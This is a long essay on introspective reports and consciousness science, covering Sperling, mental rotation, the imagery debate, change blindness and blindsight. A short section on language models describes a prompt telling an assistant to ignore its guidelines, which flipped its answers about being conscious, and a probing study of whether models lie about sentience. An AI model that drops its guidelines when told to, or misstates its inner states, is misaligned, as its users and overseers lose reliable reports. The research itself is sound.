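In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?*, Block distinguishes two things that people call consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to see, hear or be in pain. A state is access-conscious if the person or animal in it can freely use what it represents to reason or act. The two usually occur together. Block's best-known evidence that one can occur without the other is an experiment that the psychologist George Sperling published in 1960.

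Sperling flashed up to twelve letters, in rows, for a fraction of a second. People could name only four or five, although they often insisted that they had seen more. They might have forgotten the rest while naming the first few, so Sperling asked for only a sample. Just after a display of three rows of four letters vanished, he played a high, middle or low tone to tell them which row to report. He compared this to a school exam, where a few questions are enough to estimate what a student knows, provided the student does not learn the questions too far in advance.

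People could name about three of the four letters in whichever row he chose. Because they had not known which row it would be, they must have had about three letters available from every row, or nine out of twelve. The *Lecturer's Précis* of the study lists delays of 150, 300, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds before the tone. According to Hanover College, the number of available letters had fallen to the usual range by about 500 milliseconds.

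Block and Lamme accept the subjects' reports. They think people experienced all or nearly all of the letters but could get only a few into working memory before the experience faded. In Block's phrase, "phenomenology overflows access". Lamme also proposes that signals first sweep forward through the visual areas without producing any experience. In his theory, experience arises when these areas start sending signals back and forth to one another, and access comes later, if this exchange spreads to the frontal cortex.

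Sperling's subjects are not a clean example of step 2, because they believed they saw the extra letters. A heterophenomenologist records that belief, but does not yet record an experience of, say, a K at the bottom left, because a subject who has not heard the tone may have no belief about that particular letter. The dispute is over whether she experienced it as a K anyway.

In *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), Cohen and Dennett argued that she did not. Before the tone, they say, she is conscious of the few letters she attends to and has the impression that there are others whose identities she does not know. Her brain stores those identities unconsciously for a moment, and the tone lets her attend to some of them before they decay. This accounts for the nine letters without assuming any inaccessible experience.

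They also cite experiments in which people overestimate what they see. In one version of Sperling's task, researchers sometimes replaced letters with letter-like shapes, and subjects still claimed to have seen only letters. McConkie and Rayner replaced the words of a text with Xs everywhere except where the reader was looking, and readers did not notice. Observers who stare at the middle of a photograph fail to notice when it is replaced, after a brief blank, by a copy that is badly degraded around the edges.

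These results are hard to explain if people experience every letter in detail and would know if they did not. Block can explain them more easily, since he can say that spotting a swap requires comparing two displays, and that people may experience details they never compare. Mudrik and colleagues make the fairer point that "I saw a rich display" and "I noticed no change" are both reports, so the second alone cannot refute the first. In *Consciousness without report*, Usher, Bronfman and colleagues describe a middle possibility. Subjects may briefly experience particular letters outside the focus of attention, or they may experience only a statistical summary of that part of the display. The data so far allow both.

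### The colour-blind patient and the apple

Cohen and Dennett make a more general argument with what they call the perfect experiment. They imagine that surgeons could cut the connections from a patient's colour areas to the higher areas of her brain while leaving the colour areas working as before. The surgeons show her a red apple. She recognises it, because her other visual areas are intact, but she says that she sees no colour. Red used to excite her, but it no longer does, because even slight excitement would mean that her brain was using the colour information. According to Lamme's theory, everything that colour experience requires is still there, so she must be experiencing red without being able to find out. Cohen and Dennett ask what could count against the theory if this result would not.

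They later turned the case into an imaginary conversation, in which scientists keep telling the patient that she is conscious of red while she protests that the apple looks grey. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who thinks people are often wrong about their own experience, responded with another example. Scientists in another room tell a man that there is an apple on the table two feet in front of him. They put it there and are watching it through video cameras, but he sees an empty table. Whom we should believe depends on details such as whether the cameras are reliable, whether the man is acting on a post-hypnotic suggestion, and whether the scientists are moving the apple to keep it in his blind spot. Schwitzgebel thinks the same goes for the patient, and that scientists could reasonably overrule her if they had a trustworthy measure of consciousness and a good explanation of her mistake.

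The comparison is not exact, because the man is wrong about the table but may be right about how it looks to him, whereas Lamme has to say that the patient is wrong about how things look to her. Scientists can also test a camera without asking anyone about their experience, but they can validate a measure of consciousness only by starting from people's reports. Still, Schwitzgebel is right that this does not make her report final. People first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold, and they now use thermometers to correct that sense.

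Cohen and Dennett replied that they had never made the subject's words the ultimate test, and pointed to their own examples of people overestimating what they see. They objected that Block and Lamme had not said what makes an inaccessible state conscious. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene already used the term "preconscious" for information that the brain has processed and that attention could make conscious but has not. Cohen and Dennett asked what Block and Lamme were adding besides a new label.

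Experimenters have tried to answer the question by no longer asking for reports. Mudrik and colleagues say that prefrontal activity then usually drops a good deal while activity in sensory areas hardly changes, which fits Lamme's view, but that most such studies still link parts of the prefrontal cortex with conscious vision. Block objects in *What is wrong with the no-report paradigm and how to fix it* that a subject who does not have to report what she sees can still think about it, so these experiments do not separate her experience from her thoughts.

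### A noise noticed only when it stops

In *Experiencing without knowing?*, Amir, Assaf and colleagues (2023) made the most direct attempt to find experience without access by reproducing a familiar situation in the laboratory. You are working at home and would say that you hear nothing. Then the refrigerator switches off, and you realise that it had been humming and even know what the hum was like.

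Participants heard a mixture of sounds, such as barking dogs and a ringing phone, with a quiet hiss in the background in two-thirds of the trials. The experimenters switched off the other sounds one by one while asking questions about them. When only the hiss was left, they asked, "Do you hear something?" Then they switched it off and asked whether the participant had noticed any change. Finally, they played two hisses and asked which one had been in the trial.

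Across 103 participants, people denied hearing the hiss and then noticed it stop in 12.3 per cent of the trials that contained one. Amir and colleagues analysed the 40 participants who did this at least four times. On those trials, they chose the right hiss about 71 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. When they had heard the hiss all along, they were right about 82 per cent of the time. A second experiment tested whether people could do as well after hearing only a very short burst, as if they had caught just the end of the hiss. Amir and colleagues concluded that neither hearing only the end nor unconscious processing fully explains the result, and that their participants had experienced the hiss without having access to it.

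A heterophenomenologist would record that the participant at first believes she hears nothing and a few seconds later believes there was a hiss, noting the time of each belief. She may have heard the hiss all along without noticing, or her brain may have stored the sound unconsciously and she became conscious of it only when it stopped. Liad Mudrik, one of the researchers, has since moved towards the second account. In 2025 she and her colleagues proposed that a state is conscious only if it has the right sort of content and the rest of the system has access to that content. Without access, the content is processed unconsciously, though it can become conscious in retrospect. On their view people can still experience more than they report, because reporting makes extra demands on memory and language.

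Phillips replied in 2026 that this settles the dispute by definition, and called it "a partisan coup, not a negotiated peace". Block claims that experience without access is possible. That claim may be false, but nobody can show that it is by using "conscious" only for states with access. Phillips also thinks that Mudrik's group, like Cohen and Dennett before them, attack a stronger claim than Block's. They object to experiences that could not possibly influence behaviour, while Block's claim requires only experiences whose content is not available at the time for reasoning, action and report.

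The hiss illustrates the weaker claim because participants later used what they had heard. The perfect experiment therefore does not apply to this case, and scientists can investigate it. They still have to decide whether participants heard the hiss without noticing it or became conscious of it only afterwards. Participants cannot tell them which, just as the earlier subjects could not say whether they had forgotten the word "cold" or never seen it.

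## The possible explanations of a report

The investigator has listed what the woman with the two drawings believes, chiefly that she turned a greyish shape until it matched, and has put off asking whether any of this happened. Next he looks for what made her believe it, which could be something in her brain, the drawings, her past or his own questions. Then he compares the causes he finds with what she said.

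Comparing a report with what researchers find seldom gives a plain yes or no. Dennett wrote in 2007 that whether people's claims to rotate mental images are true is a judgement call about how well those claims fit what researchers later learn. He compared this with asking whether a shaman was right to say that demons had got into his patient, now that the demons have turned out to be bacilli, a question he called ultimately political.

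### Five options and a working list

Dennett also set out five things that a report of inner pictures might be:

1. meaningless noise that only resembles speech
2. a lie
3. a sincere account that is true of nothing
4. an account that is true if we read it loosely
5. an account that is true of some non-physical medium, where a grey shape can turn although nothing in the skull is grey or turning

An investigator who has interpreted the woman's words has already set aside the idea that they are noise, and his precautions make a lie unlikely. Loosely true statements are more common than they might seem. Programmers talk about files sitting in folders, and Dennett observed that nobody objects or needs reminding that this is officially a metaphor. Heterophenomenology does not rule out a non-physical medium, but anyone who believes in one has to explain how a shape turning in it could cause the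 woman to press a button.

These options sort reports by whether they are true. An investigator designing an experiment also needs to know what produced the report, so a longer working list of possible causes is more useful.

| Explanation | What happened in the woman's case | Evidence that would favour it over the next row |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate report | Something in her brain took the whole shape through the angles in between | Partway through, she recognises a drawing at the angle she should have reached faster than one at any other angle |
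| Apt metaphor | Nothing literally turned, but the process was enough like turning for her words to be a good guide to it | Predictions based on her words come true, for example that bigger turns take longer |
| Misdescription | She did something else, such as comparing corners, and chose the wrong words for it | She changes her account when a better question gives her better words |
| Illusion | A shape falsely seemed to her to turn, because of something about the drawings or her visual system | Most people get the same false impression from the same drawings, and it persists after they learn that it is false |
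| Confabulation | She had no access to how she did it and supplied a plausible story | She keeps adding detail even when the experimenter rewards her for saying "I don't know" |
| Shifted response criterion | She had a faint impression of turning and counted it as enough to say yes | She says yes less often when mistakes cost her more, whatever she thinks the experimenter hopes for |
| Compliance | She gathered that the experimenter wanted to hear about turning | As against an accurate report: she stops mentioning it when someone with no stake in the answer asks |

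Several of these explanations can be true at once. A subject might compare corners, describe this loosely as turning, and emphasize the turning to please the experimenter. Researchers have standard tools for dealing with some of these explanations. As Dennett notes, psychophysicists have used signal detection theory since the 1960s to allow for the response criterion, because the subject controls it but cannot reliably say where she has set it.

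### Illusion and confabulation

Illusion and confabulation have different causes, but they are easy to confuse because each can lead a sincere person to give a false account, which is Dennett's third option.

If two lines of equal length have fins at their ends, pointing inwards on one line and outwards on the other, the line with the outward fins looks longer. It still looks longer after you check with a ruler that it isn't. Lengthening the fins a little usually changes the effect. The false impression depends on the drawing in a regular way, so a psychologist can study it like any other response to a stimulus. Dennett points out that researchers who study size illusions take people's judgements as their data, and that none of them would assume there are images of different sizes in people's brains.

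A patient with severe memory loss has been on a hospital ward for a month. When a doctor asks what he did this morning, he describes a trip to the office. He isn't lying, and nothing on the ward looked like an office. He can't remember his morning and describes what his mornings used to be like. If he had spent the morning in the garden, he would probably have told the same story.

Unlike an illusion, which is false by definition, a confabulated account can be true. If the patient had gone to the office that day, his story would have been right, even though he would still have had no access to the fact. The woman may also have confabulated a correct account, if she only inferred that she must have turned a shape. Finding that a report is true therefore does not rule out confabulation. To do that, the investigator has to change what went on and see whether the report changes with it.

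### Turning shapes against the clock

The woman's session is a simplified version of a real experiment reported in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971). Eight adults each saw 1,600 pairs of line drawings over eight to ten one-hour sessions. Each drawing showed an arm-like object made of ten cubes, with three right-angled bends. Subjects pulled a right-hand lever if both drawings showed the same object and a left-hand lever if they did not. In half the pairs, the objects were mirror images of each other, so nobody could tell them apart by spotting a feature that only one had. In the other half, the drawings showed the same object at angles that differed by 0 to 180 degrees, in steps of 20. The object had turned either flat on the page, like a clock hand, or in depth, like a revolving door.

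Subjects took about one second to pull the right-hand lever when the two objects were at the same angle. At 180 degrees they took between four and six seconds, depending on the person. In between, the time rose in a straight line. Shepard and Metzler tested for a bend in the line for each subject and each type of turn, sixteen cases in all, and found no significant one. They put the average speed at roughly 60 degrees a second, which gives

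response time in seconds ≈ 1 + angle ÷ 60

So half a turn takes about 3 seconds, plus one second for everything else. The slowest subjects needed closer to 5 seconds for the half turn. By the average figures, the woman who answered after 2.4 seconds spent 1.4 seconds turning, enough for 84 degrees. If the investigator finds that her drawings were 80 degrees apart, her account fits the time she took. If they were at the same angle, she had nothing to turn and took oddly long to answer.

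All eight subjects said that they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other, that they could do this only up to a certain speed, and that they could turn it about any axis with equal ease. Shepard and Metzler noted that "introspective reports must be interpreted with caution", but the response times agreed with the claims about speed and axis. Turns in depth, for example, took no longer than flat turns.

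Goldman objected that researchers simply rely on what subjects believe about their own experience, and this experiment is Dennett's main counterexample. Subjects always say that they rotate images. Dennett argues that if psychologists had taken their word for it, nobody would have needed to time them.

Confabulation does not easily explain the straight line. Someone who makes up a story afterwards has no reason to have spent twice as long over twice the angle. Compliance explains it little better, since nobody told these subjects to use images. To fake the result, they would have had to guess the hypothesis, judge the angle in each of 800 matching pairs and delay each response to match, while getting only 3.2 per cent of all answers wrong. An accurate report, an apt metaphor and some kinds of misdescription remain possible.

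One detail in the interviews suggests misdescription. Subjects typically said that when the objects were mirror images, they had tried to turn one end of one object to match the corresponding end of the other, and then found that the free ends did not match. They described working in parts, which is not quite the same as turning a whole object and looking at it.

In 1976, the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter tracked eye movements during a version of the task and found that people glanced back and forth between the drawings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Rotation*, they argued that bigger angles take longer because people need more glances to compare the features, not because they turn an image. If so, the woman did something that takes longer at bigger angles, as turning would, but her description of it is wrong.

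This explanation does not fit a task that Lynn Cooper and Shepard had already tried in 1973. They showed people a single tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or backwards. People still took longer the further the letter was from upright, even though there was no second drawing to glance at. The times fit a straight line less well, however. In some of her later experiments, Cooper told people to form and turn images of irregular shapes they had memorised, and the times again fell on a straight line. These instructions tie the times more closely to deliberate imagining, but they also give subjects a much better idea of what the experimenter hopes to find.

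The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports that people blind from birth show the effect, although researchers generally believe that they have no visual images. Presumably they imagine turning the shape by touch. So some entries in the woman's catalogue could be true and others false. Something like turning may have caused her to say that the shape turned, while her belief that it was greyish may have another cause, or she may have supplied the colour because the investigator asked.

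### Pictures or descriptions

Even if some process does go through a series of angles, we can still ask what it works on. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn holds that mental images are "depictive", and Pylyshyn (2002), in *Mental imagery*, quotes his definition. A depictive representation is a type of picture in which each part of the object corresponds to a pattern of points in a space, and the patterns are arranged as the parts are. The space need not be a physical surface. It can be like an array in a computer's memory, which the program treats as a grid no matter where the machine stores the numbers.

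The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn defended what he called a null hypothesis, that people use the same kinds of symbols to reason about how things would look as they use to reason about anything else, and only the subject matter differs. He admitted that he did not really believe this, and thought only that nobody had yet properly explained how images differ.

Pylyshyn accuses his opponents of mistaking what people know about the world for the way their brains work. He imagines a box that gives out English words in Morse code. Because of the spelling rule "i before e except after c", pairs of short pulses (i) usually come before single short pulses (e), except after two long-short pairs (c). An engineer could take the box apart and never find out why, because the pattern comes from what the pulses represent. The same box would produce a different pattern if someone fed it another language.

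He applied this to a 1978 experiment in which Kosslyn and his colleagues asked people to memorise a map, imagine it, and focus on one place, such as the church. When the experimenter named a second place, people pressed a button as soon as they could "see" it in their image. They took longer when the two places were further apart on the map. Kosslyn concluded that images have something like real distances in them.

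Pylyshyn thought that people were only doing as they were told. They know that a real glance takes longer to cross a bigger distance, so when asked to imagine looking across a map, they include the delay. If someone asks you to imagine a whole performance of the *Minute Waltz* and you finish in ten seconds, you haven't done what they asked. People may be unable to put such knowledge into words, which is why he calls it tacit.

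His test was to change what people believe about the task. If the effect changes with their beliefs, it comes from their knowledge and not from the fixed machinery of imagery. With Liam Bannon, he gave people a map with a light at each place, wired so that turning one light on turned another off, and let them play with it. Then he asked them to imagine the map and press a button when they could see the next light come on. The distance between the lights made no difference to how long they took. In another experiment, people had to give the compass direction from the second place back to the first. They still had to concentrate on the second place, but distance again made no difference.

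These results count against Kosslyn's inference about distances but do not discredit the subjects. People who said they had scanned across the map may have been right, because they had imagined scanning it, as the experimenter asked. The theorist went wrong by treating an accurate report of what someone imagined as a report on how her brain stores maps. Kosslyn's side replied that nobody had claimed that people must scan every image they use.

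Pylyshyn did not think that tacit knowledge explains mental rotation. He accepted that the effect is robust and that changing people's beliefs would probably not remove it. He also accepted that people experience the object as turning, and he was content to call this mental rotation, but he questioned whether it is how they solve the problem. He thought it more likely that they rework a description of the object one part at a time, through a series of small angles, because doing it all at once would overload working memory. In a 1979 study, he had found that the apparent speed of rotation depends on how complicated the figure is and on what people have to do with it afterwards. That would be strange if people were turning a rigid picture, because a photograph turns just as easily however much it shows.

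So even on Pylyshyn's account, the woman's word is fairly good, because something passes through the angles in between and takes longer when there are more of them. He would call her report an apt metaphor, since he insists that no pattern of codes literally moves in a circle, and "smoothly" may be a misdescription. On Kosslyn's account, if she has a depictive image and her brain shifts its points step by step, her report is close to accurate, as long as the grey isn't taken literally.

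Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) replied that tacit knowledge does not completely explain the findings about imagery, if it explains them at all, and that it is not clear what sort of theory Pylyshyn is offering. Both points are fair, at least for rotation, where he had conceded that tacit knowledge was not the answer and offered only a sketch of an alternative. They also argued that the differences between imagining and seeing are as consistent with depictive images as the similarities are, and that knowledge about the brain is crucial to settling the matter.

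The point about the brain is harder to assess. Visual areas of the brain can be active when people imagine things, and some of these areas are laid out rather like a map of what the eye sees. In a commentary printed with Pylyshyn's article, Dennett agreed that this does not settle the question, because researchers have yet to establish when vision itself uses pictures.

But Dennett also defended the idea of an image with no physical picture. Suppose someone takes a mosaic apart, posts each tile to a different friend, and keeps a numbered list of who has which. The picture no longer exists, but they can still find out whether it contained a row of four black tiles surrounded by white ones by checking the list and writing to the right friends. A brain could use an image in this way wherever it stored the pieces. Pylyshyn objects that such a "functional" space has whatever properties the theorist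 gives it. Two cells of an array in a computer, for example, are neighbours only because of the way a program reads them. Dennett thought that experiments on what people find easy, hard, quick or slow could show whether the brain works like this, but that by 2002 they largely had not.

Pearson and Kosslyn (2015) later announced the end of the debate in *The heterogeneity of mental representation*. They argue from more recent evidence that people do not always rely on language-like representations and can also use depictive ones. This rules out the null hypothesis in its strict form, but it does not show that people use a depictive image when they compare two drawings of cubes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Imagery* describes the debate over format as dominating an earlier phase of research, and criticizes psychologists for still paying more attention to what imagery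 is than to what it is for.

Researchers still disagree about how mental rotation works. Some think it involves brain areas that plan movements. If they are right, the woman gave the investigator a better clue by twisting her hand in the air than by saying that the shape was grey.

### Shakey

Nobody knows exactly what happens in the woman's brain, so Dennett turned to a machine whose workings its builders knew completely. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute built the robot, called Shakey, in the late 1960s. It moved around a room on wheels, carrying a television camera, and a large computer controlled it by radio. If someone typed an order to push a box off a platform, Shakey could find the box, push a ramp into place, roll up the ramp and push the box off.

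To tell boxes from pyramids, Shakey's computer turned each camera frame into an array of 0s and 1s, found the boundaries between light and dark, and classified the corners where the boundaries met. A Y-shaped corner meant a box. Visitors could follow this on a monitor, where bright lines appeared around the edges of the object. Shakey would have found the box just as well with the monitor off, because the computer worked only on the digits.

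In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett imagines that Shakey could talk a little more and was asked how it tells boxes from pyramids. It might answer that it searches long strings of 0s and 1s for certain patterns, that it draws white lines around the edges in its mind's eye and then looks at the corners, or that it doesn't know and some things just look boxy. Dennett thinks each answer would be true in its way, at a different level of detail. Which one Shakey gave would depend on how much of its visual processing the designers had connected to its speech.

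Shakey's answer about white lines is the one that sounds like the woman's. Shakey has no white lines, no eye for them to appear in and no images in any ordinary sense, but its computer does find edges and examine corners. This fits the one of Dennett's five options in which the report is true if read loosely. Nobody who knows how Shakey is wired would look for a non-physical medium in which the lines are really white.

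That reading assumes that the edge-finding causes the answer. If the designers had instead stored the sentence as a recording that played whenever anyone asked, the words would be the same, but an engineer could delete the edge-finding program without changing them. The answer would then be much more like a confabulation, or even mere noise, although it would still happen to fit what the computer does. An investigator could discover this only by interfering with the edge-finding and asking Shakey again.

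Dennett did not explain how to make the connection. He admitted in 2007 that this omission might hide a fatal flaw in the example, though he saw no obstacle in principle and knew of nobody who had developed the objection. A believer in qualia can accept everything he says about Shakey and still deny that the woman is like the robot. The example shows that a system could report inner pictures without having any, so her report of one does not prove that she has one.

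### Language models

Researchers now ask what causes the statements that language models, the programs behind chatbots, make about themselves. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) found that the phrase "As an AI language model" never occurs in the 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces) of general text used to train the Pythia models, but occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in the sample dialogues that turned another model, OLMo 2, into an assistant. When asked whether it was conscious, the finished assistant denied it 23 times in 25. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it said it was conscious 19 times in 25. Šekrst compares this with human subjects who give the answers an experimenter expects, and concludes that trained denials are no better evidence than trained affirmations.

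Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models*, tested whether language models lie when they deny being sentient. They trained classifiers on the internal activity of models much smaller than today's leading ones, to detect which answer a model treats as true regardless of its output. The most reliable classifier's results mostly matched the denials, even when instructions made the models answer yes. This counts against the denials being lies, but training could have produced both the denials and the internal states that match them.

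## Testing what people say they experience

Shepard and Metzler could test their subjects' reports of mentally rotating shapes because larger rotations should take longer. Researchers can test other claims about experience if they can measure something that should differ when the claim is false. Some ordinary claims, such as that we see the whole room in colour, have held up poorly in these tests, while some peculiar ones, such as that the letter A looks red, have held up fairly well.

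### Changes that people miss

If the woman with the two drawings looks up from the screen, she will probably say that she sees the laboratory around her in detail. Psychologists can test this by changing something and asking whether she noticed. Normally she would, because a sudden change produces a flicker that draws her attention. So experimenters hide the flicker by making the change while she blinks, moves her eyes or looks at a blank screen for a fraction of a second.

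People can miss changes that seem impossible to miss, an effect called change blindness. *Change blindness* (Simons and Ambinder, 2005) describes how experimenters replaced the person an observer was talking to with someone else during a brief interruption. Half of the observers did not notice. In another experiment, half of the observers missed two people in a photograph exchanging heads during an eye movement. *Change detection and saccades* describes a repeat of the eye-movement experiment with new pictures in two laboratories, in Florida and Hong Kong, where participants again missed about half of the changes.

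Most people do not expect to miss changes in what they see. In *Change blindness blindness*, Beck, Levin and Angelone (2007) asked 102 students to search a photograph for an object that was not there, such as a pair of glasses in a living room. When a student finished searching, the screen went blank for a fifth of a second, and the photograph came back with one object replaced by another. Only 39 students (38 per cent) could say what had changed. The share was 65 per cent when the picture had four objects and 9 per cent when it had ten. Another group saw the changes marked with arrows and judged whether they would have noticed them without warning. Twenty of these 24 students (83 per cent) thought they would have noticed most of them.

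The arrows might have made the changes look more obvious than they were. But other students saw the same arrows and judged how they would have done if they had been looking for a change. They predicted 71 per cent success, and people who did that task managed 78 per cent. So the students could judge fairly well how much they see when they are trying, but had little idea how much they miss when they are busy with something else. That looks more like ignorance than illusion or confabulation, since people don't find out about the changes they miss.

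These beliefs are about an ability, however, and we can learn little about experience from them, because noticing a change requires comparison as well as seeing. Noë, Pessoa and Thompson (2000), in *Beyond the Grand Illusion*, point out that the visual system may register the detail without passing it on to memory or speech. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen, in *The Grand Grand Illusion Illusion*, cites experiments in which people looked longer at a region that had changed, although they could not report any change.

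### Colour at the edges of vision

Dennett suggested a test that relies much less on memory. A person takes a playing card without looking at it, holds it out of sight at arm's length, stares straight ahead and slowly brings the card in. Most people are surprised by how near the centre of their vision the card has to come before they can tell its colour, suit and value. They may still be unable to tell a jack from a queen when the card is almost straight in front of them.

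Michael Cohen, who devised the perfect experiment with Dennett, later helped run a much more elaborate version. Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, gave 160 people virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes, and let them look around filmed scenes such as a symphony rehearsal. Seven seconds into the fifth scene, the headset began to remove the colour from everything outside a circle around where the person was looking. The colour took five seconds to fade, and the surroundings then stayed grey for eight more. The experimenters then asked increasingly pointed questions, from whether anything had seemed strange to whether anything about the colours had been different.

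In the most extreme condition, the coloured circle had a radius of 10 degrees, or about 10 centimetres at arm's length, which is less than 5 per cent of the visual field. Yet 30 per cent of participants did not notice that the colour outside it was missing. With circles of 17.5, 25 and 32.5 degrees, the figures were 50, 65 and 83 per cent. The experimenters then put everyone back in the scene and switched the outer colour on and off. All of them could see the difference, so their eyes were capable of detecting it. When 20 people deliberately watched for missing colour, they did much better, but could not reliably detect the loss beyond about 37.5 degrees.

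The visual system does use colour in peripheral vision. *Eye guidance during real world scene search* reports that it helped people find the object they were looking for.

Participants might have noticed the grey and then forgotten it, just as subjects might have seen the masked word "cold" and then forgotten it. Cohen and colleagues admit that their method may be logically unable to rule this out, but they doubt that anyone would lose the colour from 95 per cent of their visual world and immediately forget it. Their doubt seems right. A philosopher who accepts that experience can occur without access could still say that participants experienced the grey without registering it.

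One theory of why people think they see colour everywhere is that the brain fills in the edges of the visual field from memory and expectation. If so, people should find it harder to spot missing colour in a familiar scene, because memory would supply it. Nautilus' *We're Not So Blind to Detail After All* (2023) describes a later study by Michael Cohen's group in which people stared at the centre of a picture and tried to tell whether its edges had gone grey or become scrambled. They did better with pictures they already knew, which suggests that familiarity extends what people can take in.

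A small follow-up points the same way. In *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) had twelve people study several scenes in virtual reality, then turn their heads towards a view that was grey except in the middle. Just before turning, half of them saw a neighbouring part of the same scene, and the other half saw a plain grey image. The first group noticed the loss of colour in 33 per cent of cases, and the second group never noticed it. If each person had one such trial, only two people noticed, and chance alone would put both of them in the first group more than one time in five.

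A simpler explanation is that we find colour wherever we look. Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, attributes the impression of uniform richness to our eyes constantly moving and picking up detail. The vision scientist Kevin O'Regan had suggested in 1992 that whenever we wonder about some part of a scene, we immediately get the answer by looking. On this account, the impression has a stable cause. It also persists after people learn about these experiments, just as the lines with fins still look unequal after people learn that they are the same length. Illusion therefore fits best among the explanations on the investigator's list.

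### Did anyone hold the false belief?

Some vision scientists and philosophers concluded that the visual world is a "grand illusion". Noë and colleagues trace part of the argument to an assumption that seeing consists of building a detailed model of the scene in the brain. On that assumption, if change blindness shows that there is no such model, we do not see the detail we think we see. Noë and colleagues reject the assumption, arguing that an animal does not need a copy of the scene because the scene stays there to be looked at again.

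They also think that the argument misdescribes how vision seems to us. Noë, in a later summary of his views, *Précis of Action In Perception*, compares the detail of a scene to the back of a tomato. You have a sense that the back is there, but it does not seem to you that you see it. Likewise, the scene seems full of detail, but it does not seem to you that you see all of it sharply at once. If so, the experiments have not refuted anything that people believe about their experience.

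Jonathan Cohen reaches a similar conclusion by asking which belief the illusion is supposed to involve. Ordinary people must hold it, it must be false, and the experiments must refute it. He considers three candidates:

- People believe that the world is richly detailed. They do, and it is.
- People believe that the representations in their heads are richly detailed. Ordinary people have no opinion about this, and the experiments do not clearly refute it anyway, since a detail can be represented without being available for report.
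- People believe that they have visual representations at all. The experiments count only against pictures in the head, and there may be representations of other kinds.

He concludes that the only illusion exposed is "a modest and familiar one".

This is a good answer to the more exaggerated claims about change blindness, but an investigator who follows Dennett would probably record a fourth belief. If he asks the woman whether her view looks coloured out to the edges, she may well say yes. Her answer would be about how her view looks to her, not about the laboratory walls or her brain, and she need not have considered the question before. Schwitzgebel (2007), in *No unchallengeable epistemic authority, of any sort, regarding our own conscious experience*, says that people who claim a wealth of detail far out to the periphery are making reports that are "demonstrably false". It is less clear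 how many people would claim this. The virtual-reality participants were astonished at what they had missed, which suggests that many of them had assumed something similar, but the experimenters had not asked them beforehand how the edges of their vision seemed.

In *Introspective Insecurity*, the philosopher Tim Bayne accepts that people are wrong here but denies that this discredits introspection. He distinguishes direct judgements, which are about what you are experiencing now, from indirect ones, which are generalisations about what your experience is usually like. "I see thirty degrees of the world in sharp detail" is an indirect judgement. When the card comes in from the side, people say "I can't make it out", which is a direct judgement and apparently a correct one. The card test therefore has to rely on people's direct judgements to refute their general belief about vision.

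Bayne's point applies well to the card but less well to the headset. A participant who says that nothing was different about the colours is talking about a scene she left seconds ago. Her answer is much closer to a direct judgement than to a theory about vision in general, though it still depends on her memory and on what she attended to.

### Blind patients who say they can see

The error is far greater in Anton's syndrome, in which blind patients say that they can see. The syndrome is named after the Austrian neurologist Gabriel Anton, who described such patients in the 1890s, and it usually follows strokes that destroy the visual areas on both sides of the brain. Patients walk into furniture and cannot count fingers held in front of their faces. Asked to describe the doctor's tie, a patient may confidently describe one that the doctor is not wearing, and he may blame his mistakes on poor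 light or mislaid glasses.

Doctors usually call this confabulation, and the excuses fit that explanation. But the tests directly show only that the patient cannot see the doctor or the furniture, not that he has no visual experience. In 1995 the neurologist Georg Goldenberg and his colleagues described a patient who had lost nearly all of the primary visual cortex and at first denied being blind, but could still form vivid visual images. They suggested that the patient had mistaken these images for sight. Such a patient would be wrong about the room and about the source of the experience, but right about having a visual experience.

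*On the Unreliability of Introspection*, a response to Schwitzgebel's book on the subject, treats the patients' mistake as a "basing error", a belief about experience that is not properly based on the experience itself. In its example, a newcomer at an initiation is threatened with a glowing poker but is actually touched on the neck with ice. He believes he feels burning heat, although his evidence is a sensation of cold. The article argues that introspection goes wrong only in this way, whereas eyes can give even a careful person misleading evidence. Even if this is true, it would not help an investigator much, because he has access to the patient's belief but not to the experience the patient should have based it on.

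Blindsight is the reverse of Anton's syndrome. In 1974 the neuropsychologist Lawrence Weiskrantz and his colleagues described a patient known as D.B., who was blind in the left half of his visual field after surgeons removed part of his right visual cortex. He said he saw nothing there. When the researchers pressed him to guess, he could point to where a light had flashed and tell vertical lines from horizontal ones and an X from an O. He insisted he was only guessing, and the results surprised him.

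In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett stressed that blindsight patients need prompting and do not spontaneously act on what they detect. Dennett's investigator would record that D.B. believes he sees nothing on his left, and would then have to explain both that belief and his good guesses.

D.B.'s denial may be accurate, in which case his brain processed the shapes without any experience of them. Or he may have had some faint experience that he didn't count as seeing, which would be the shifted response criterion from the investigator's list. He sometimes spoke of a feeling that a shape was smooth or jagged.

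### Glimpses that people do not report

Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey tested this possibility in 1997 with another blindsight patient, G.Y. A person asked whether there was a light can say no out of caution, but caution makes no difference if he has to say which of two intervals contained the light. Azzopardi and Cowey calculated G.Y.'s sensitivity in each task in a way that allows for caution, and found that he was still more sensitive when he had to choose between intervals. Sighted people looking at very faint lights showed no such difference, so caution and dim vision alone did not explain G.Y.'s results.

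Ian Phillips nevertheless argued in 2021 that blindsight is badly degraded conscious vision that patients are reluctant to report. One possible reply to Azzopardi and Cowey is that a patient's standard for saying yes may drift from trial to trial. Such drift lowers measured sensitivity in a yes-or-no task but not in a choice between two intervals, so it could produce the same gap between the two tasks.

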